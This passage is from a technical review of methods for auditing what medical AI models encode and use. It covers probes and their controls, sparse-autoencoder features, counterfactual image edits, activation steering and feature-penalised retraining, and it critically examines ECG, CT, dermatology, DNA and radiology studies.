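The second is that the network needs heart rate to interpret another measurement. The QT interval shortens when the heart beats faster, so cardiologists correct it for heart rate. Suppose the interval is the sum of a part that changes with age and a part set by heart rate. A network could estimate age by subtracting the heart-rate part. Its estimates would then be unrelated to heart rate across patients, but they would change if someone altered the heart rate without changing the QT interval.

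The probe gives the same R² in both situations, so it leaves open whether the network uses the heart rate it encodes.

Attia and colleagues take the heart-rate result as evidence that some features are natural to ECGs, whatever the network's task. The similarity of the two columns fits this. They also suggest that the absence of other features is a sign of meaningful learning, because each network selected what its own task required. The results fit that idea less well, because the five measurements with the lowest R² are the same in both networks: the duration of the T wave, the PR interval, and the height, width and area of the Q wave, a small dip before the main spike. If each network had dropped what its task didn't need, the two lists would probably differ more. Software may simply measure these features imprecisely, which would limit the R² that any probe can reach.

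### Comparing two whole sets of features

A probe deals with one parameter at a time, whereas canonical correlation analysis compares all of a layer's numbers with all of the annotated parameters at once. It finds the weighted sum of the layer's numbers and the weighted sum of the parameters that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the next-best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until there are as many pairs as parameters.

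With 245 measurements there can be at most 245 pairs. In the age network, 13 pairs had a correlation of 0.85 or more, and 8 of those reached 0.9. In the sex network, 15 reached 0.85 and 10 reached 0.9. The measurements overlap heavily, so 245 is a misleading total to compare these counts with. Attia and colleagues found that 14 combinations of the measurements account for 90% of their variation, which is close to the number of pairs that reached 0.85 in each network.

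The match between 13 or 15 and 14 is less informative than it seems, because canonical correlation ranks pairs by how closely they correlate, regardless of how much of the variation in the measurements they cover. A strong pair could reflect a minor difference between two leads that accounts for 1% of the variation. The R² values for single measurements are a better guide, and they show that the networks encode the heights of the main waves well and some durations poorly.

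Canonical correlation also needs a lot of data, because it picks the weights that make the two sets correlate most, even if the match is due to chance. Attia and colleagues chose the weights and calculated the correlations on the same 50,000 recordings. With that many, sets of 640 and 245 random numbers per recording would give a highest correlation of about 0.18, so chance doesn't explain their results. With 1,000 recordings, random numbers would give about 0.99.

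### Controls for a probe

A high R² or AUC shows that the probe can predict the parameter from the layer's activations. Four controls help establish how the information got there and whether the probe would work on new patients.

| Control | How to run it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Replace the parameter with made-up labels and fit the probe again | A probe that succeeds by memorising cases |
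| Untrained network | Fit the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights | Information that gets through such a network without any training |
| Raw input | Predict the parameter from the image, signal or text by a simple method | Information that is just as easy to read without the network |
| Held-out patients | Test the probe on patients, and ideally hospitals, that played no part in fitting it | A probe that recognises individual patients |

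*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the random-label control, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced for language models in 2019. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which used artificial sequences, probes for whether a count was odd or even reached at least 99.97% accuracy on the real labels and about 50% on shuffled ones. The control can also expose a weak result, as in *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which used models that answer questions about images. Selectivity there was above 25 percentage points at one position in the model but below 10 at another.

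In medical data, it is best to give all of a patient's scans the same random label. If the probe then predicts the random labels of held-out scans better than chance, some patients probably have scans in both the training and held-out sets.

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* compared three brain-scan networks with the same design: one trained on about 41,000 brain scans, one trained on CT scans, and one with random weights. A probe could read the scanning site even from the untrained network. Scanners leave traces in an image, and random filters pass some of them on. Finding the site in a trained network is therefore no evidence that the network learned it in training.

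Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, measured how large this effect can be in networks that process DNA. The probes' task was to distinguish bacterial DNA from the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The table gives their scores on stretches of 8,000 DNA letters as Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification.

| Network | Trained | Same design, untrained |
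|---|---|---|
| GENERanno | 0.979 | 0.418 |
| Evo 2 | 0.974 | 0.704 |
| megaDNA | 0.910 | 0.260 |
| Caduceus | 0.835 | 0.723 |

Training added only 0.11 to the Caduceus result, which without the last column would look like good evidence that the network had learned to recognise phages. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that untrained DNA networks did as well as trained ones in earlier studies because the tasks were too easy to reveal the benefit of training.

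A single untrained network may be unusually good or bad by chance, so *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) used five sets of random weights for one of its image networks. It also left another design out of its counts because an untrained copy could be an unfairly weak control. That design rescales its numbers using averages collected during training, which an untrained copy doesn't have.

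Attia and colleagues do not report results for an untrained network. If heart rate could be read from an untrained network with an R² of 0.8, the result for the age network would reflect its design and the signal more than anything it learned about age. The sex network is a partial substitute for this test, since it was trained on a different task and heart rate could be read from it almost as well.

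Lindsey and colleagues ran something close to a control for the raw input. They shuffled the letters within each stretch of DNA, which keeps the proportion of each letter but destroys their order. Their classifiers' coefficients then fell to between about 0 and 0.13, so the classifiers had been relying on more than the proportions.

The discharge summaries need the same kind of test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could read the disease category almost equally well from the earliest layers onward, and the summaries include a section stating the diagnosis. A classifier that only counts words might do nearly as well, and comparing it with the probes would show what the networks add.

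The simple method has to suit the parameter. A weighted sum of raw voltages would predict heart rate poorly because the beats fall at different moments in each recording, but a short program that counts spikes would predict it almost perfectly. If a linear probe succeeds, the network has put heart rate into a form that a weighted sum can read, though the information was already easy to get from the recording.

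**Held-out patients.** When Vaidyanathan and colleagues split their data by patient instead of by summary, the average AUC for one model fell only from 0.881 to 0.877, so recognising patients had contributed little to the score. Attia and colleagues describe their split in terms of recordings, not patients. A probe with 640 weights fitted to 50,000 recordings can memorise little about individual patients, but splitting by patient would show whether memorisation affected the result.

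### Concept activation vectors

A probe that passes all four controls still leaves open whether the score depends on the parameter. Concept activation vectors go one step further by combining a probe with the rest of the network. Researchers collect cases with and without a concept, such as narrow arteries, and record one layer's numbers for each. They then find the direction in which the numbers change from the cases without the concept to those with it. If *v* is that direction, with length 1, and *f* is the part of the network that turns the layer's numbers *h* into the score, the sensitivity for one case is

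*S* = [*f*(*h* + ε*v*) − *f*(*h*)] / ε,

where ε is a very small step. A positive *S* means that a small move towards the concept raises the score. Researchers usually report the share of cases in which *S* is positive, and repeat the procedure with random groups of cases to see how large a share can arise by chance.

For a measurement such as artery width, dividing cases into "narrow" and "wide" discards information. The regression form avoids this by fitting a linear probe that predicts width itself from the layer's numbers. The probe's weights, rescaled to length 1, are used as the direction. If the probe's R² on held-out cases is near zero, the sensitivity to that direction is meaningless.

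The choice of direction matters when features are correlated. Suppose a layer of the stroke network holds only two numbers, one for yellowing of the lens and one for narrowing of the arteries. Each has a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.7, and the score equals the yellowing number. The simplest direction runs from the average of the wide-artery cases to the average of the narrow-artery cases. Because patients with narrow arteries also tend to have yellower lenses, this direction points partly towards yellowing. The score's sensitivity along it is 0.57, although narrowing has no effect on the score.

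Regression does better here because it gives all the weight to the number for narrowing, so the sensitivity is zero. But if the layer records narrowing with some noise, at a reliability of 0.8, the regression puts some weight on yellowing to compensate, and the sensitivity rises to 0.32. As with partial correlation, imperfect measurement alone can make an unused feature look used.

### Ten channels in a CT network

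In *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026) used the difference between averages to find out how many of a network's numbers a probe needs. They studied Pillar-0, which turns a chest CT scan into 1,152 numbers. For each of 18 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, they used 600 scans to rank the numbers by how well each one alone separated scans with the finding from scans without it. They then built a probe from the top ten numbers and tested it on 1,564 other scans.

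| Probe | Average AUC over 18 findings |
|---|---|
| Best single number | 0.752 |
| Best ten | 0.798 |
| Best fifty | 0.804 |
| All 1,152, same method | 0.793 |
| All 1,152, classifier trained on about 39,000 scans | 0.833 |

The AUCs of the ten-number probes ranged from 0.928 for fluid around the lungs to 0.652 for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that each finding "lives in" about ten channels, but the last row of the table suggests that the other channels also carry useful information. A difference between averages can't use that information because it ignores how the channels overlap. Their own removal test also suggests that the other channels are useful, since setting a finding's ten channels to zero lowered the average AUC by only 0.006. They nevertheless write that the finding's score "collapses" when those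 channels are removed.

The team also applied the method to Merlin, a network trained on abdominal scans, and reached an average AUC of 0.733 for the chest findings. Much of the chest information that a probe can recover therefore doesn't depend on training with chest scans. Testing a network with random weights would show how much depends on training at all. Pillar-0's AUC fell to 0.686 on 3,630 scans from another institution, a much larger drop than splitting by patient caused in the language-model study.

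These findings are also not good examples of biology that a network learned without being taught, because Pillar-0 trained on scans together with text, and a network can learn such findings from text.

### Matching sparse-autoencoder features to annotations

Single channels often respond to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more features than it has numbers by spreading each one over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, explain the method for a medical audience. The autoencoder rewrites a layer's numbers *x* as a longer list of features *c*, and then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from that list. Training minimises

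|*x* − *x̂*|² + α Σ|*c*|.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards keeping most features at or near zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, such as 40 or 100.

The autoencoder never receives the annotations, so researchers have to match its features to them afterwards:

1. Calculate every feature for every case in the auditing dataset.
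2. On half of the patients, calculate how well each feature predicts the annotated parameter.
3. Choose the best feature.
4. Report how well it does on the other half.

The last step is essential because there are so many features to choose from. With 100 cases that have the parameter and 100 that don't, the best of 8,192 random features would have an AUC of about 0.66 on the cases used to select it.

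Vaidyanathan and colleagues matched features in this way in 11 language models, using 8,617 discharge summaries. Each autoencoder had 16,384 to 131,072 features. On the half of the data not used to select features, the best single feature for each disease category reached an average AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the five Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the six Gemma models. Linear probes that used all of a layer's numbers reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the 11 models. A single feature therefore contained much of the information available to a full probe.

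The team also tested whether the ten best features for each disease category respond to a patient's situation or just to medical words. In the Qwen models, the name of a diagnosis alone activated an average of 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten. Summaries from a neighbouring category activated 0.3 to 0.6, and sentences about geography, sport or food activated almost none. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical narrative. The low activation on neighbouring categories is good evidence that the features are specific. The result for bare diagnoses is weaker evidence, because a few words give a feature fewer chances to become active than a long summary does.

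When the team applied the same directions to questions written by patients, the AUC in the Qwen models ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. In each of the five models, none of 2,000 random shuffles of the labels gave an AUC as high. The information carries over to another kind of text, but only weakly in some models.

### Naming features without annotations

Researchers can also start with the features and try to name them, though experts may disagree about the names. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one doctor might label as a heart attack and another as unstable angina. They recommend using such features to audit a model, not to validate its advice.

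Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, automated the naming of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three networks: one for abdominal CT scans, one for radiology reports and one for laboratory results. The autoencoders produced 4,285 features from the data of 14,652 Stanford patients. For each feature, a language model compared 20 cases in which it was strongly active with 20 in which it was not, and wrote a one-sentence description. To test the description, a language model then used it to sort 40 shuffled cases from other patients into active and inactive.

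This is a sensible test, but a description can pass it and still be incomplete. If a feature responds to both an enlarged spleen and cirrhosis, and most patients with one have the other, a description that mentions only the spleen will sort most cases correctly. Holland and colleagues found that describing some features required a combination of findings.

The team then tested which features predicted any of 141 diseases first recorded one to four years after the scan. They found 4,463 associations, involving 397 features. For instance, one imaging feature for calcium in the aorta predicted 10 of 13 kidney outcomes. Of the 4,463 associations, 69.3% held among other Stanford patients and 74.3% at a community hospital. At the Mayo Clinic, the team could test only the imaging and report features, and 54.7% of the associations for those features held. The team calculated the original p-values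 as if repeated scans of one patient were independent, so these replications are better evidence.

Only 26.8% of the associations remained in the original data after adjustment for age, sex, smoking, other clinical variables and up to ten other features. The number involving ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, fell from 68 to 14. Liver disease often causes ascites, so the feature was probably a proxy for liver disease in many cases.

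A model can also encode a parameter without having a separate feature for it. Doctors use protein in the urine to judge the stage of kidney disease, but Holland and colleagues found no single feature for it. Patients with the most urinary protein were spread over four features that mainly reflected low albumin in the blood. Someone who looked only for a matching feature might conclude that the laboratory network doesn't encode urinary protein, even though a linear probe could still recover it from several features together.

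### A prophage feature that worked unevenly

Evo 2, the largest of the DNA networks that Lindsey and colleagues tested, shows why a named feature needs testing as a detector. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder on its internal numbers and identified a feature, f/19746, that became active at prophages, which are stretches of phage DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. They presented the feature as an example of biology that Evo 2 had learned without labels.

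Lindsey and colleagues tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 known prophages. In some genomes it activated cleanly at the prophages, but in others it was noisy throughout or active mainly outside the prophages. After smoothing the signal and filtering out short regions, they got an average Matthews coefficient of 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal numbers reached 0.680 on the same genomes, and geNomad, an established tool that also searches for known viral genes, reached 0.794.

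An average of 0.636 is respectable for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages. Some of its apparent errors may be correct, because the list of known prophages is incomplete. The team reviewed 305 unlisted regions that at least two of the tested models had flagged, and judged 22 to be likely phages. But the feature hardly works in some genomes, which the average doesn't show and a researcher who looked at only a few favourable examples would have missed.

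Lindsey and colleagues offer two explanations. Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria to encode their prophages well. Or it may encode them across several features, of which f/19746 is only one. Fitting a linear probe to all of the features and testing it on the genomes where f/19746 fails would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe detects the prophages there, the network encodes them and the single feature was too narrow. If the probe also fails, the first explanation becomes more likely, although a non-linear probe might still succeed.

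## Testing whether the model uses the parameter

Every check so far compares different patients, who differ in many ways besides the parameter. An intervention compares a case with itself. For the stroke network, an investigator could redraw the arteries in a photograph so that they are narrower, run the network on both versions, and average the change over many photographs:

effect = average of [*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)],

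where *f* is the model, *x* the original image and *x*′ the edited one. The patient's age, lens and camera are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain a change in score. This works only if the edit changes nothing except the arteries, which is hard to achieve.

Interventions can also reveal features that correlations miss. The small bleed appears in only 1 photograph in 2,000, but an investigator can paint one into 500 photographs and measure the effect in each. Changing only the heart rate in a recording would reveal that a network uses heart rate, even if it does so only to correct the QT interval.

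### Generating images that change the model's answer

Drawing a different artery is difficult, and drawing a convincing melanoma is harder, so researchers often use a generative network to make counterfactual images, which are versions of a real image altered just enough to change the model's output. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* to examine five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps.

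1. For each classifier, they trained a generative network to turn a photograph into two similar, realistic versions, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
2. They discarded pairs that failed to produce those answers or had visible flaws.
3. Two dermatologists, who did not know which version was which, said which looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.
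4. The team counted how often each difference appeared, and in which version.

For every classifier, the most common difference was darker pigmentation in the lesion. The darker version was usually the malignant one, which matches how dermatologists judge lesions. The exception was the classifier ModelDerm on close-up images taken through a skin magnifier, a type missing from its training data. But hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and the pinkness of the whole image also differed. Because the dermatologists could describe anything they saw, they found influences that a fixed list of clinical features would have missed.

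The app Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, although other classifiers in the study diagnosed real images more accurately.

The counts depend partly on how common a feature is, how readily the generative network draws it, and how easily people notice it, so they do not measure how strongly the feature affects the score. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested pinkness directly, by shifting the colours of 20,260 images with a formula and running the classifiers again. Making the images pinker lowered the output of one classifier, DeepDerm, by as much as 0.17 and raised that of another, Scanoma. Both effects were in the same direction as in the counterfactual images. This is the study's strongest evidence because it does not depend on the generative network, but few clinical features are as easy to edit as colour.

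In the generated images, malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin. The generative network may have merged skin tone with lighting, so the images cannot show whether the classifier responds to skin tone or lighting.

Rotem, Gilboa and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to embryos. They trained a classifier to separate high-quality from low-quality blastocysts, using 11,211 time-lapse films from three clinics. A second network, DISCOVER, converted each image into a short list of numbers, each meant to control one visual property. The team varied one number at a time and asked embryologists what had changed in the image.

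The two most influential properties were the blastocyst's size and the quality of its trophectoderm. The third, which standard grading does not cover, was the appearance of the fluid-filled cavity. The cavity looked denser and more granular in embryos the classifier rated highly.

DISCOVER found no property corresponding to the inner cell mass, even though the training labels explicitly depended on it. Rotem and colleagues suggest that several other properties together may have contained the same information, so a feature's absence from the properties DISCOVER finds is weak evidence that the classifier does not use it. Expert grading standards shaped the labels, so the trophectoderm result does not show that the classifier learned a feature it was never taught. The same test would be harder to run on iDAScore, because an edit would have to look consistent across as many as 128 images of the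 same embryo.

### Changing one named feature

To test a parameter chosen in advance, researchers need to set it and record the output. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a generator for this purpose in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. It turns random noise into a skin image and has seven controls, one for each feature on a checklist dermatologists use for melanoma. The team raised one control from 0 to 1 while keeping the noise and the other six controls fixed, then measured the change in each classifier's output.

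The table gives the average change in logits (the logarithm of the odds) for six melanoma classifiers. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 2.7.

| Feature raised | Average change in logit |
|---|---|
| Pigmentation | +2.77 |
| Regression (areas where the lesion has faded or scarred) | +2.17 |
| Blood vessels | +0.29 |
| Pigment network | +0.05 |

The team trained nine more classifiers on the same data with different random starting points. The pigmentation control raised the output of all 15 classifiers, by an average of 3.12 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 23. It also raised the output of all six classifiers trained on another dataset. The effect of fading did not carry over consistently to those six.

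Correlations on real images gave a very different ranking. When Rahman and colleagues predicted the first six classifiers' outputs from all seven features and average colour, blood vessels always had the largest weight and fading always had a negative weight. The controls had problems too, so this difference doesn't show that the intervention was right and the correlations wrong.

### Unrealistic edits and edits that change several features

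A model's response to an image unlike any real photograph is weak evidence of how it responds to photographs of patients. In an early test, about four in five of Rahman and colleagues' generated images had average colours outside the range that covers 99% of real ones. Changing only the colour shifted the classifiers' outputs by 0.84 to 2.49 logits on average, so the abnormal colours could have distorted every result. The team traced the fault to the average colour of the starting noise. Setting it to a realistic value reduced the share of images with abnormal colours to 7–13%.

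The controls also changed more than one feature. The team measured this by rating the generated images with a second network trained on dermatologists' labels. Raising the pigmentation control increased the pigmentation rating by 3.2 standard deviations, but it increased the blue-white veil rating by 7.2. Only four of the seven controls raised their own feature's rating more than any other control did.

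If the side effects are known, researchers can partly correct for them. Suppose an edit to the stroke photographs narrows the arteries by 1 standard deviation but also makes the lens 0.3 standard deviations yellower, and the score rises by 0.3. A second edit makes the lens 1 standard deviation yellower and narrows the arteries by 0.1, and the score rises by 1. If the effects add up in a straight line, and *n* and *y* are the effects of narrowing and yellowing,

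*n* + 0.3*y* = 0.3 and 0.1*n* + *y* = 1.

The solution is *n* = 0 and *y* = 1, so yellowing explains both changes.

Rahman and colleagues did this with a regression over all the generated images. The veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the effect of the pigmentation control, while pigmentation and overall colour accounted for more. Blood vessels had a positive effect of 0.40 to 1.25 logits, partly cancelled because the same control reduced other features. The classifiers therefore probably respond to blood vessels, as the correlations suggested. But the measured features and colour explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the classifiers' responses, so unmeasured changes may also matter. The disagreement about fading remains unexplained.

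Researchers can test the method on classifiers trained to detect a known feature. Rahman and colleagues trained some to detect a single checklist feature, so the control for that feature should have had the largest effect. At first, it didn't for the blue-white veil. They had trained that classifier to separate the quarter of images with the most veil from the quarter with the least, but veil is so rare that the two groups differed more in blood vessels. The team then paired images that differed in one feature and were closely matched on the other six. With these pairs, the method identified the right feature in all 16 classifiers (four for each of the four best controls), while concept activation vectors identified it in 11.

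The vectors had a weakness in two of the three network designs. In those designs, only averaging and a weighted sum follow the layer that the team tested, so a small step in a given direction changes the score by the same amount for every image. The share of images with a positive sensitivity can therefore only be 0 or 1.

The team also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled diagnoses, so these classifiers could not have learned anything about melanoma. Eleven of them still responded more to pigmentation than to the other features, so a ranking alone would have been misleading. The size of the effect was more informative. Measured against the normal spread of each classifier's outputs, the pigmentation effect averaged 0.23 standard deviations in the shuffled classifiers and 1.01 in the six trained on the real diagnoses. However, one of those six fell below 0.88, the 95th percentile for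 the shuffled classifiers.

A placebo edit is a simpler precaution. For the stroke network, the placebo is to erase the arteries and redraw them at their original width. If the score changes as much as it does when they are redrawn narrower, the network is responding to traces of the editing. DeGrave and colleagues reduced the same risk by comparing two generated images, so that any flaw they shared would cancel out.

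### Changing the numbers inside the network

If researchers have access to the network's layers, they can alter the representation instead of the image. They first use a probe to find a direction *v*, of length 1, that corresponds to the parameter. If *h* is the list of numbers a layer computes for a case, they can strengthen the parameter or remove it:

strengthen: *h*′ = *h* + α*v*
remove: *h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*.

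The step size is α, and a negative α weakens the parameter. The rest of the network then runs as usual on *h*′, and the researchers record how the score changes.

Removal became known in language research as amnesic probing, a method introduced by Yanai Elazar and colleagues. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as removing the directions a probe has found and measuring how much the model's performance falls. This shows what the model uses only if the original last layers stay in place. The study of 24 patient characteristics in chest X-ray networks retrained its classifier after each removal, so it measured whether the remaining information was enough for a new classifier.

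These interventions show that a direction affects the score, but investigators still name the direction after a feature it correlates with. In the two-number version of the stroke network, the direction from wide to narrow arteries also points partly towards yellowing, the only feature that affects the score. Removing that direction would roughly halve the standard deviation of the scores, so an investigator might wrongly conclude that the network uses artery width.

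### Steering a radiology model

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes a probe and a steering test for 41 findings on X-rays. For each finding, the developers computed a direction by subtracting the average representation of cases without the finding from the average representation of cases with it. On held-out cases, the probes reached a mean AUC of 0.873 for 17 chest findings and 0.895 for 24 bone and joint findings.

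The steering test added or subtracted a finding's direction in cases without that finding. It then measured the change in the logit of the first piece of the finding's name, which indicates how likely the model is to begin writing that name. At strength 1, the added step was as long as the average representation.

| Finding | Probe AUC | Subtract, strength 1 | Add, strength 1 | Add, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
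| Pacemaker | 0.956 | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.832 | −4.32 | +1.36 | +1.39 |
| Pneumonia | 0.843 | −3.82 | +1.09 | −0.57 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) | 0.785 | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 |
| Soft tissue swelling | 0.907 | −10.07 | +11.41 | +11.42 |
| Fracture | 0.800 | −8.86 | +1.54 | +1.52 |
| Loose body in a joint | 0.999 | −3.89 | −3.75 | −3.70 |
| Ankylosis (a fused joint) | 0.915 | −9.91 | −9.74 | −10.21 |

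Subtracting the direction lowered the logit for all 41 findings. Adding it raised the logit at both strengths for 8 of the 17 chest findings and 11 of the 24 bone and joint findings. The developers call these 19 directions bidirectional and conclude that the model uses them. They describe the other 22 as dependable for detecting and suppressing a finding.

That description is too favorable, because for 21 of the 22, adding the direction lowered the logit at both strengths, just as subtracting it did. If adding and subtracting both make the model less likely to name a fused joint, they may simply be disrupting the model. The steps are large enough to do that. A step at right angles to a representation turns it by 45 degrees if the step is as long as the representation, and by about 63 degrees if it is twice as long.

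The 19 bidirectional findings are better evidence, because adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects. But the developers report no comparison with random directions of the same length, so it is unclear how often this would happen by chance. That comparison, along with smaller steps, would help separate a specific effect from general disruption. Subtracting the direction in patients who have the finding would also help, since there was little reason for the model to name the finding in patients without it.

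Some of the directions also overlap. Those for atelectasis and consolidation (the filling of the lung's air spaces with fluid or other material) have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so a push towards atelectasis also moves the representation 77% as far towards consolidation. Measuring only the first piece of a name adds to the uncertainty, because "pleural effusion" and "pleural thickening" begin with the same word.

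A high probe AUC did not reliably indicate which findings could be steered both ways. For chest findings, the average AUC was higher for those that could be steered both ways (0.93) than for the rest (0.82). For bone and joint findings, it was lower (0.87 versus 0.92). The probe for a loose body was almost perfect, but adding the probe's direction made the model less likely to name one.

The developers trained Harrison.Rad 1.5 on radiologists' reports as well as images, so none of these findings is an example of medical knowledge that a model acquired without being taught.

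### Editing concepts in an added layer

In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) let clinicians edit named concepts instead of abstract directions. They started with existing networks for ovarian ultrasound and chest X-rays and left the image-processing layers unchanged. They translated these layers' output into the representation of BioMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text, and estimated a list of concepts from the result. The ultrasound list had 34 concepts, such as fluid in the abdomen and solid parts in a cyst. A new classifier then made the diagnosis from the concepts alone.

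To explain a wrong answer, Thapa and colleagues' program sets the most influential concepts to 0 or 1 and looks for the smallest set of changes that corrects the answer. They describe this as separating causal concepts from spurious ones. It shows which concepts the new classifier uses, but the experts they consulted still have to judge whether a concept is medically relevant.

The edits also affect only the new classifier, not the original. On 164 ultrasound cases, the original was right 89% of the time and the new one 85%, so they must have disagreed on at least six or seven cases. Changing a concept may therefore reverse the new classifier's diagnosis without revealing anything about why the original made its own. The method is more useful for building a model that people can correct. Retraining the new classifier on successful edits raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 75.3% on a harder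 set of 644 cases, or about eight more correct answers.

### When a probe and an intervention disagree

An intervention can fail because it comes too early or too late in the network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, the object-counting study from the first section, shows how. Its network divides an image into squares and computes a list of numbers for each, plus a summary list that produces the final count. The study ran the network on an image with two objects and on a copy with one removed, then copied the numbers at one position from the first run into the second and let that run finish.

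In the middle layers, copying the numbers for the object that was in both images could change the answer from one to two. That square looked the same in both images, so its numbers must have contained something about the rest of the picture. In the last layers, copying a square's numbers had no effect, although probes worked best there.

The summary list showed a similar mismatch. A probe could read the count from the list by the middle layers, but copying the list changed the answer only near the end. The study's tentative explanation is that the middle layers are still adding information from the squares to the summary, which partly overwrites a copied one, while the last layers add none.

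The study used one network, simple black shapes and 20 pairs of images, so it cannot show how common such mismatches are in medical models. Wang and colleagues examined two language models at 19 points during training and found a related pattern. Probes for 12 properties of language usually improved steadily, while the training error's sensitivity to the probes' directions often peaked and then fell, or peaked several times.

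Researchers should therefore intervene at several layers of a medical network, including layers where the probe did poorly, before concluding that the network does not use a parameter. Editing the image avoids having to choose a layer, because the edit's effects pass through the whole network.

### Retraining without the feature

The remaining approach is to train a new network that cannot use the parameter and see how well it performs. *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals* (Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues, 2020) does this for atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the heart's upper chambers beat chaotically. Cardiologists recognise it by irregular intervals between heartbeats and the absence of the P-wave, the small wave before each main spike.

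The team trained networks on 8,482 ECG recordings and penalised them for representing known features. Training minimised

classification error + λ × dependence between *f* and *g*,

where *f* is the list of known features, *g* is the network's last 512 numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The measure of dependence is zero only if the two lists are statistically independent. The team also gave the known features directly to the final layer, so that the network had no reason to reconstruct them.

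They then tested how well a small classifier could detect atrial fibrillation from the network's 512 numbers alone. Guessing would give 50%.

| Features the network could not represent | Accuracy from its numbers alone | Accuracy from those known features alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | – |
| Heartbeat intervals | 57% | 93.9% |
| P-waves | 58% | 87.3% |
| Both | 52% | 95.5% |

Activation maps showed which parts of the recording the networks responded to. When the team ruled out heartbeat intervals, the response moved towards the start of the P-wave. When they ruled out P-waves, it moved towards the main spike. With both ruled out, accuracy was not significantly better than guessing. Beer and colleagues conclude that networks for this task mostly learn features cardiologists already know.

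The low accuracies are weaker support for this than they appear, because the penalty almost guarantees them. Heartbeat intervals alone give the right diagnosis 93.9% of the time. If the network's answer is independent of the intervals, it will agree with the interval-based diagnosis only about half the time. The network can be right only when it agrees with that diagnosis or when that diagnosis is wrong, so its accuracy cannot be much above 50% + 6.1%, or about 56%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 63% without P-waves and 55% without either. The observed accuracies are all close to these limits. The accuracies would be low even if the recordings contained other excellent signs of atrial fibrillation, because any excellent sign must correlate with the intervals.

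A better test is whether adding the network's numbers to the known features improves accuracy. Adding them raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.5% for the intervals and from 87.3% to 89.7% for P-waves, but lowered it from 95.5% to 92.1% when both sets of known features were used together. The network's numbers therefore added little information to the known features, which supports the paper's conclusion about the task.

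As with the retrained binge-drinking network, this does not show how the original network worked. The original could have relied entirely on heartbeat intervals, and its replacement could have used P-waves only because the penalty left no better option.

Beer and colleagues showed this more clearly in a second experiment, in which they trained a network to recognise REM (rapid eye movement) sleep from recordings of brain activity. They could read the strength of the signal in four frequency bands from the network with an average R² of 0.72. They then trained another network with the penalty, which reduced the R² to about zero. Accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 90.2%, while always answering "not REM" would be right about 80% of the time.

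The frequency bands are therefore unnecessary for the task, but the first network may still have relied on them heavily. To find out, researchers would have to alter the strength of one band in the recordings and see whether that network's answers change.
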